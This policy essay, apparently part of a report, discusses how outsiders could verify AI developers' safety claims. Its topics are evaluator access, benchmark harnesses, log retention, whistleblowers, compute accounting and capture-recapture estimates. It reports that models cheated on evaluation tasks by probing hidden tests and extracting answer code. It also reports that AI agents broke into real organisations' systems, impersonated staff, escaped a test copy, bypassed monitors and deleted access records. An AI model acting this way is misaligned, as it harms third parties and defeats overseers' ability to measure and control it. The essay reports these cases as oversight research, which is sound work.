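Companies can reasonably refuse to share test questions to keep the answers out of a model's training data. An evaluator can build a similar test instead, but if its result differs, nobody will know whether the report was wrong or the new test was harder. Outsiders also have difficulty confirming which model they are testing. They normally reach a closed model over the internet and see only its answers, so they have to trust the company to serve the version named in the report.

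METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, got fairly good access when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release (METR, 2026). OpenAI provided both the final version and one without the usual guardrails, along with the model's raw reasoning and a setup guide for outside testers. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published text.

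METR says that review, which it understood as a check for confidential information, did not lead it to change any conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

For the shared database, evaluators should at least have the right to publish a short verdict: reproduced, not reproduced, or unable to check. If the developer refused to cooperate at some step, the entry should record which one. The developer would lose some credibility but keep its secrets. Even a complete check starts from a report, so it can't reveal a model that nobody reported.

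### Two scores on the same games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of general intelligence. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and goal by experimenting. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need, so a model that finishes a game after many wasted actions scores lower than one that works out the rules quickly.

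To play, a model needs a harness, which is software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and manages its memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

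Those two runs also used different settings for how much the model reasons. At the "high" setting, Astra scored 54.8% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. At "low", it scored 17.5% with the Standard harness, less than the 35.2% it scored with reasoning switched off. So honest testers could have reported a score as low as 17.5% or as high as 99.9% for the same model on the same games.

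OpenAI had argued for the adapter's approach before Astra came out. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how preserving reasoning and condensing old messages raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI prefers the higher score, but it has a good point, because its products use these settings. ARC Prize wants a common harness so that it can compare models from different companies fairly.

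The higher score matters more in a capability report, because someone trying to misuse a model would use the best harness available, but a common harness is better for comparing two companies' models. Scores from different harnesses are easy to compare by mistake. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, and TNW had done the same in its own coverage. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still a large improvement.

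Checking every combination would be expensive. ARC Prize lists costs for six reasoning settings with each of the two harnesses, and the twelve costs total about $359,000. A small institute would have to choose a few, so the report should identify the settings that gave the developer its best result.

### Three time horizons for one model

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. Models tend to fail more often on longer tasks, and METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour time horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a person two hours. This doesn't mean that the model can run for two hours, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's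 *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, and the estimate depends heavily on how those attempts are counted. In some tasks, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn what the hidden tests were. In another, it extracted secret source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness.

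| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can reliably measure |

Scoring cheating as failure probably understates the model's ability, because it might have completed some of those tasks without cheating. Scoring it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit is more than five years of full-time work.

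METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. METR's independent judgement therefore relied partly on evidence from the company whose model it was assessing.

The cheating also belongs in the entry, because finding and exploiting flaws in a test is itself a capability. METR notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a second evaluator could get different figures without making a mistake.

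An entry therefore needs more than the name of a test and a score. Besides the number of runs, it should specify the harness and what it lets the model remember, the reasoning setting, the set of tasks, and the margin of error. It should also give the number of runs in which the model cheated and the result under each way of scoring those runs. An evaluator who gets a different figure can then look for the cause before accusing anyone of a false report. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, a problem raised in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). This makes a low score weaker evidence than a high one.

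### A figure that outsiders can't reproduce

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company used Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Claude "leads" at AL4, meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area of the work at AL5.

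To calculate the index, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

An outsider with a Claude account can't repeat this, because the evidence is confidential messages and documents. A separate copy of Claude isn't a very independent rater, since two versions of the same model may share blind spots. Anthropic also has an interest in the answer. A high figure could impress investors and supports chief executive Dario Amodei's call to slow down AI development, while a low one would help the company argue that automated research isn't yet dangerous.

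Suppose the rater misses 10% of the tasks that belong at AL4 and wrongly puts 10% of all other tasks there. If the true share of tasks at AL4 is p, the index will show 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p). A reading of 26% would mean a true share of 20%.

The earlier figure makes an error this large less likely. Anthropic put the share at less than 1% in February, according to Mint, though Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1% in March. If the rater had wrongly promoted 10% of tasks then, the share could not have been so low. But this reasoning holds only if Anthropic rated the older work the same way and the error rate hasn't changed. The error rate may have grown, because with more tasks near the border between collaborating and leading, the rater has more chances to get one wrong.

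An evaluator with access to the records could settle much of this. People could rate 400 randomly chosen tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. If they rated 26% of the tasks AL4, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. At 15 minutes a task, the rating would take 100 hours. The sample would need to give each kind of task the same weight as the index does, and the raters would need to agree on what "leads" means.

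METR has already done a similar check of Anthropic's reasoning, though not of this index. It saw non-public material when it reviewed the company's case that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that conclusion, so an outsider with confidential access can evidently still publish an unfavorable finding.

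Anthropic has urged other developers to publish similar figures using a public method, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*. This would make the figures easier to compare, but it would not let outsiders check the private data behind them. Until someone outside the company checks that data, the database should list the 26% figure as supported only by the company's own assessment.

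### Who could do the checking

Government institutes are the obvious choice for cyber and biological tests, because they can protect sensitive results and don't depend on developers for money. But developers are still mostly free to refuse them access, and a government may not want its institute to embarrass an important domestic company. Many countries also lack the skills to run these tests. The World Internet Conference study found that most of the countries it examined were better prepared in their institutions than in technical evaluation and verification.

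Non-profit evaluators can be more independent of governments and can specialise. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it is no longer tiny. But companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, according to METR's *Featured Research*. An evaluator that depends on such help may worry about losing it after a harsh report, even if nobody threatens to withdraw it.

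Developers also worry about security. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models this year and later probed its systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but a company could reasonably hesitate to send the weights of its best model to an evaluator with few security staff. If the evaluator tests the model on the company's own systems, the company doesn't have to send the weights.

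Embedded evaluators work inside a developer, with access similar to an employee's. They could check claims about models that the developer never releases, and they could re-rate a sample for Anthropic's index. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo is an evaluator that hopes to do this work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the problem's early origin supports it.

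Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture first, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is in charge of the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter to embedded evaluators having other significant business with the developers they assess, which Accenture has with Anthropic. Anthropic was also discussing trials with non-profits that would use their own money, which would be a better test of embedded evaluation.

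On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo, METR and Goodfire. It presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised.

Evaluators inside a company also need employees who will talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. A contract for embedded evaluation should therefore list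 what employees may tell evaluators and protect employees who share that information.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims and report publicly. This would suit the shared database well because each entry already contains a claim.

If auditors needed a licence, an authority could punish bad checking by taking it away. But a licence alone doesn't remove the conflict of interest that arises when companies pay their own auditors, as they also do in financial auditing. In 2000, the American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding enormous debts. US law has since barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. A similar rule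 for AI would probably exclude Accenture from auditing Anthropic.

The White House accord encourages companies to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", but CNBC found that funding, access and reporting lines were still unsettled. Even if a law required audits, auditors would need an agreed standard, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores show how hard it is to write one. Auditors could start with simpler checks, such as whether an entry matches the test logs and includes all the runs. Institutes and specialist non-profits would be better at judging whether the test itself was good.

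Developers that both choose and pay their evaluators can favour lenient ones. If all frontier developers instead paid a levy into a common fund for evaluations, evaluators would depend less on the companies they check. The database's office could then assign the evaluators.

### Whether other countries would accept the result

A country without its own testers has to rely on someone else's result or do without one. CADE describes the international network's work on comparable tests, which would make it easier for members to accept each other's results but doesn't oblige them to.

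The rules for sharing chemical safety data are a useful precedent. Since 1981, OECD countries have had to accept safety data from one another's laboratories if the laboratories followed agreed test methods and quality rules. Each government inspects the laboratories in its own country, and other countries evaluate its inspection programme. Each government still decides for itself whether to allow a chemical. Countries could likewise accept that an AI model succeeded in six of ten runs under stated conditions, while each decides how dangerous that is.

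A model may change after it is tested, so a result should count only for the version and conditions recorded in the entry. The institutes could also practise by all running the same test on one open-weight model. If their scores differed by ten points, a ten-point disagreement about a closed model would be weak evidence that a report was wrong.

Regulators can also stop accepting each other's approvals after a disaster. Regulators around the world had largely relied on the American approval of Boeing's 737 MAX. After the second fatal crash in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did, and European regulators insisted on their own review before it could fly in Europe again.

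Mutual recognition of test results between the United States and China would be lopsided. Anyone can download and test Chinese open-weight models, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models with no company involvement. Chinese institutes can't test closed American models in the same way, so China would have to trust an American or British result.

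The World Internet Conference report calls for countries to coordinate verification so that others can check and compare safety commitments. This suggests that the principle has support among Chinese researchers, though the report does not represent the Chinese government. A tester in a third country might be acceptable to both the US and China. Singapore is a plausible candidate because it organised Casper and Mindermann's report, whose contributors include people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. But American companies would still have to give a Singaporean tester access to their closed models, and the US government would have to let them.

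## Finding what was not reported

An evaluator who checks a report knows which model to test and what to test it for, but someone looking for unreported capabilities or uses has to guess where to look. Even if they find none, there may be some elsewhere. Nuclear inspectors faced this problem in Iraq.

### Inspecting what a country declares

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Under its standard agreement, a country declares what nuclear material it has and where it keeps it. Inspectors measure the material, compare it with the country's records, and use seals and cameras to detect removals between visits. If a store should hold 40 kg of plutonium and inspectors find 32 kg, the country has to explain the missing 8 kg, which is roughly what the IAEA assumes a country needs for a first bomb.

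Iraq accepted these inspections. The inspectors regularly visited its declared material at Tuwaitha, a research complex near Baghdad, and found no sign that Iraq had diverted any. After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the earlier inspectors had not visited. Iraq's declarations had been largely accurate about the material they covered, but they left out the weapons programme.

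The IAEA's main response was the Additional Protocol, which it approved in 1997. A country that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, its relevant research and its factories for enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, often with only 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to look for traces of uranium or plutonium. More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but joining is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

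The IAEA also words its conclusions carefully. For a country with only the standard agreement, it concludes at most that the declared material stayed in peaceful use. It considers concluding that all the country's nuclear material stayed in peaceful use only if the country also has the protocol. The database's operator could follow this example by never calling a country's or company's entries complete just because they had passed their checks.

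A nuclear weapons programme needs uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can weigh, and big plants whose traces can last for years. AI capabilities and uses, by contrast, leave no material to count. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, and a model can gain an ability through better instructions or a new tool. Inspectors also have no expected total to compare with the reported one.

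Even the developer doesn't know everything its model can do. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every situation it might encounter. A company could report everything it knew and still leave out an ability that a customer discovers a month later. A fair reporting duty would therefore cover what a contributor knew and what an agreed set of tests would have revealed.

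The agreed tests would let the operator find some missing results by counting. If every released frontier model had to take six tests and a company released two models in a year, the operator would expect 12 results and would notice if it received 11. It still would not know about a third model that the company had kept private.

### How the Hugging Face break-in came to light

The victim was the first to disclose the break-in at Hugging Face. On 16 July 2026, three days after the attack ended, the company announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had attacked it. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and told the public the next day.

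Three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, later worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They published their report on 26 August. OpenAI could redact it, but the investigators stated that, except where they noted otherwise, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. According to Redwood Research, roughly 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July. The investigators read a subset of the agents' transcripts.

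They had far better access than outsiders normally get, but more evidence was still appearing in September. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found signs that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and probed the company's servers as early as 13 May. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event. Its August report mentioned the theft of a user's credential, but researchers thought the probing went beyond what the report described.

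Wiedermann-Moeller said that catching this behaviour in May could have prevented the much bigger attack in July. This is plausible, and OpenAI has admitted that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. But warnings are easier to recognise in hindsight, and nobody knows what the company would have changed.

Cases at other developers came out over the same weeks. Anthropic searched its old evaluations and announced at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations. The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents target obscure sites, Anthropic reveals 4th hacking incident* (2026) reports that the search missed a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into real systems during a hacking exercise in January. Anthropic disclosed this case on 9 September.

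In May, Google's Gemini model guessed passwords and got into the websites of three real companies during a security test run by the firm Irregular. Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal approached it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), which relays The Verge. The Verge also said that Irregular was involved in similar incidents with models from Meta and OpenAI.

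| Case | When it happened | Who brought it to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main attack on Hugging Face | Ended 13 July | Hugging Face | 3 days |
| Unauthorised actions in a UK government test | From 25 July | The AI Security Institute's own security team | 3 days |
| Early probing of Hugging Face | From 13 May | An independent researcher, in September | About 4 months |
| Attempted hack of Library and Archives Canada | 28 May | The research lab Transluce, on 28 September | 123 days |
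| Gemini's entry into three companies' sites | May | The Wall Street Journal, by 19 September | At least 111 days |
| Agents' misuse of the service urlquery.net | From 6 March | Transluce, on 23 September | 201 days |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | Anthropic, on 9 September | At least 221 days |

The two quick discoveries came from organisations that noticed something wrong on their own systems. Most of the others came from people searching old records. Few people had a reason to look for stray agents before July, which explains some of the delay, so future delays may be shorter. But the table includes only cases that somebody eventually found.

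GovAI points out that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and through disclosures by AI companies, breached companies and government evaluators. Because several jurisdictions already required incident reports, GovAI takes this as a sign of important gaps in those rules.

### Victims and evaluators

Computer owners are well placed to notice a break-in, but many don't. Australia's agencies missed the break-in at the Medicare portal. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found activity by OpenAI's agents on its sites once it looked for it (Willison, 2026).

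A victim may also prefer to stay quiet. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *What Also Happened*, quotes OpenAI as saying it notified dozens of third parties and published anonymised summaries of what its agents did. By his account, OpenAI lets the targets decide whether to disclose. This protects a hospital that hasn't yet fixed its website, but it means outsiders can't tell which of the summarised incidents they already know about. The shared database could let victims file confidentially, so that its operator would know their names even if the public did not.

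Evaluators can cause incidents as well as discover them. The UK's AI Security Institute investigated its own test because staff saw unusual data transfers out of its research systems, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* (2026). The institute had to establish what counted as one incident. It catalogued 19 unauthorised actions across the ten affected runs but traced most of them to a single line of activity by one agent.

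An evaluator can also fail to notice its own mistake. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the firm invented a company name for one test and discovered only later that the name matched a real internet domain. In a handful of runs, models tried to get into that domain.

Because Irregular works for several developers, one report from it could have exposed cases at Google, Meta and OpenAI. If evaluators had to report incidents themselves, the database would not depend on each developer's decision to report. This would also have helped with Google's case. Google said it kept the episode quiet because it considered it "mistaken identity" and not misalignment. The owners of the three websites would probably still call it a break-in, even if Google's description of the model's behaviour is fair. The rule for evaluators should depend on what happened to the other party's systems,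 regardless of whether the model misidentified them.

### Logs

Developers can search their past activity only if they have kept records of it. Arent, in notes on a talk by two OpenAI researchers, reports that OpenAI used more than 3 million GPU hours to review more than 7 billion agent trajectories, which are step-by-step records of what an agent did. That is about 1.5 seconds of one GPU's time per record. Software must have done nearly all the reading, so the review may have missed unfamiliar kinds of behaviour.

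Outsiders have made good use of records that developers do not control. Two reports from Transluce, which studies and tests AI models, rely on public logs. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) uses records from a service for scanning suspicious web pages. Agents had used the service to get around limits on their internet access, and it kept public records of about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) adds data from a Portuguese web archive. It reports failed hacking attempts against the US Department of Education and Library and Archives Canada, and no sign that agents had obtained any non-public information.

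It is easier to establish from these searches that something happened than to establish who was responsible. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Transluce could not confidently link the Canadian attempts to OpenAI, though they resembled activity it had already attributed to the company's agents. The link was stronger for attempts on an American education data service and an Australian health institute. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* (2026) reports that these attempts shared features with a swarm of agents that OpenAI had confirmed as its own.

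Logs can also disappear. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government websites*, the forensics firm Asymmetric Security found that OpenAI's agents had collected data from 55 websites through temporary inboxes and private accounts, then deleted the access records or made them inaccessible. The firm could not tell whether the agents meant to hide what they had done or were working within the limits of a test.

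The delays in the table suggest that developers should keep logs of training and test runs for at least a year. With a 90-day limit, Anthropic would have deleted the records of its January case by the end of April, months before it started looking. Keeping customers' conversations for a year would be much more intrusive, but most of the incidents above happened in runs that involved no customers.

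A developer could also compute a short digital fingerprint of each day's logs and send it to the operator. If someone altered the logs later, the logs would no longer match the fingerprint. This check would not reveal agent actions that were never logged.

### Journalists and employees

Journalists can find out about events that leave no public trace, because people inside companies talk to them. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), citing Axios, reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had bypassed monitors or guardrails. Most of the incidents were not public, and none of the non-public ones was known to have caused tangible harm. OpenAI had published six cases in its first batch on 16 September.

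The gap between six and tens of thousands is hard to interpret because the larger figure might include incidents as minor as a model trying a blocked command once during an internal test. Few people would want a separate international report about that. The number of missing reports depends heavily on the rule for what contributors must report. Periodic totals would be enough for minor cases, as they would for uses.

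Employees could reveal things that victims and log searches would not, such as a dangerous test result in a company's laboratory or a ministry's secret use of a model. After the Hugging Face break-in, an anonymous OpenAI insider alleged that related incidents had been happening for some time. Transluce's later evidence from the spring is consistent with the allegation but does not confirm its details.

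Other whistleblowers have been less specific. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned and publicly criticised the company. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes him calling for changes in culture, beyond specific rules or new laws. His criticism could help an investigator decide which company to examine more closely, but it doesn't identify a missing entry. The operator should ask whistleblowers who use a confidential channel for details it can check, such as the name and date of a test.

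Whistleblowers would probably expose some countries much more than others. An engineer in California can resign and give interviews, but a government employee who reveals an intelligence agency's use of AI may go to prison, or face worse in an authoritarian state. If most tips came from open countries, those countries would appear to hide the most.

### What computing records reveal

Another approach is to track AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways for governments to check each other's AI development, even when some are trying to cheat. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, because data centres may be hard to detect and the chip supply chain is narrow. Inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras. This would require no new technology,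 but governments would have to let the inspectors in.

Scher and Thiergart call the next step compute accounting. A data centre records what its chips did, inspectors verify as much of the record as they can, and the operator then has to show that the unverified time was too short for a forbidden training run.

If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, would take about 69 million chip-hours. A data centre with 100,000 such chips has 240 million chip-hours in 100 days. If inspectors can account for 230 million of them, the remaining 10 million are not enough for a run of that size.

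But developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. Seven data centres with 10 million unverified chip-hours each would have enough between them. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may therefore have to monitor fairly small data centres too. They also doubt that outside measurements such as power consumption could reliably show what kind of work a data centre was doing if a government was trying to hide it.

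Computing records would be most useful for showing the operator when to ask a company about a possible missing report. If they showed that a company had finished a very large training run in March and no new model had appeared in the database by June, the operator could ask what had come of the run.

These records reveal much less about what a model can do. Two training runs of the same size can produce models with quite different abilities, and a change that takes little computing can add a new ability after training. Tests are also easy to hide, since the data centre's 10 million unverified chip-hours could include 100,000 tests of 100 chip-hours each. The records reveal little about uses either, because the same chips running the same model could be summarising hospital notes or looking for flaws in foreign software. An inspector could tell these uses apart by reading the requests and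 answers, but intelligence services would not allow that, and patients should not have to accept it.

Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work for a wider range of claims. Most of the technical methods they describe still need years of development.

### Estimating how many reports are missing

Even without finding the missing reports, the operator could estimate their number by comparing two lists, a method biologists use to count animals. In an invented example, developers list 40 incidents, outside researchers independently list 30, and 12 incidents are on both lists.

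The researchers found 12 of the developers' 40 incidents, or 30%. If they were equally likely to find any other incident, their 30 incidents should also be about 30% of the total, which must then be about 100. For lists of a and b incidents with m in common, the estimate is

N = a × b / m = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different incidents, so about 42 are missing from both. This estimate is rough because only 12 incidents appear on both lists. A standard 95% confidence interval for the total number of incidents runs from about 65 to 130.

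The estimate is too low if the two lists share sources. Suppose there are 100 incidents, but both lists draw on the same newspapers, so the overlap rises to 20. The formula now gives a total of 60. The lists contain 50 different incidents, so only 10 appear to be missing from both, when the true number is 50.

| Incidents on both lists | Known incidents | Estimated total | Estimated missing |
|---|---|---|---|
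| 6 | 64 | 200 | 136 |
| 12 | 58 | 100 | 42 |
| 20 | 50 | 60 | 10 |

Real lists often share sources. For example, AIAAIC supplied some of the AI Incident Database's entries, so comparing those two would underestimate the total. Developers' reports are not fully independent of outside research either, since OpenAI acknowledged the German wiki episode after researchers had published it. The operator could reduce the problem by counting an incident on the developers' list only if the developer reported it before anyone else.

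Differences in severity cause a similar error. Both lists are likely to include a large break-in and miss a small one, so they overlap more than they would if all incidents were equally easy to find.

Anonymous reports have the opposite effect and raise the estimate. If the operator failed to match five of the 12 incidents that appear on both lists, it would count an overlap of only 7, and the estimate would rise to about 171. To match reports, the operator would need the names of the organisations involved, even if it never published them.

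The method also can't estimate the number of incidents that had no chance of getting onto either list, such as an army's secret uses of AI, because they don't affect the overlap. It works poorly for capabilities too, because outside researchers can't independently list test results that companies keep private. The estimate is useful mainly for incidents that affected somebody outside the company, and it should come with a range.

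### When both sides can publish

On the same day in November 2026, Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI published accounts of the same incidents. Trajectory is a firm that tests AI models, and its agents had tried to hack Epoch's website.

On 20 October, Trajectory asked agents to find the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and told them never to give up. About 40 of them started looking for administrator passwords and private test logs on Epoch's real website, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*. Epoch noticed and set up a hotline for the agents to write to its staff. Within three hours, Epoch received 36,411 requests at a decoy address and 487 messages, some from agents posing as Epoch employees. Trajectory discovered what had happened when it reread the agents' transcripts, and told Epoch the next morning.

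The two agreed to continue the tests on a local copy of the site, but on 23 October some agents worked out that it was a copy and returned to the real site. From 26 October, Epoch took part in further tests knowing that the agents would have internet access. Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* (2026) reports that Trajectory suspended all its safety tests on 2 November. According to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026), the agents accessed no private data.

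Epoch and Trajectory each knew things that the other did not. Epoch had a record of what reached its servers, but it had not independently verified which model was responsible. Trajectory identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon and knew what instructions it had given. Google was told about the tests, but Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* notes that it was not known whether the company had improved its protections. The shared database's operator could link the two accounts and ask Google for its own.

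Trajectory was unusually frank about its mistakes. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*, it admitted that it had started without Epoch's consent and lacked extra safeguards, and it now recommends strictly isolated environments even for tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It also described a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave (Neely, 2026, *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*).

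Neely argues that no law made either organisation publish, and that each did so because it was certain the other would. This fits the reporting condition, because Epoch had noticed the agents on the first day and Trajectory could hardly expect to keep the incident secret by staying silent. But this is one episode, and Neely concedes that both organisations had reputational reasons to be open, so Trajectory might have published anyway. A large company with a contract or a lawsuit at stake might have asked the other side to sign a confidentiality agreement.

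The database could have a rule that neither party may veto the other's report. Services Australia could then have filed its own account without waiting for OpenAI's consent. Epoch has also proposed that evaluators get informed consent before a test, monitor it while it runs and report fully afterwards. This would give the operator a second account even if the victim had noticed nothing.

A private capability test has no victim who might report it, but an outside evaluator may have been involved. The evaluator could send the database operator a list of the models it had tested and the dates, without the results. If the list included a test from March and the developer had filed nothing by June, the operator would know which model to ask about.
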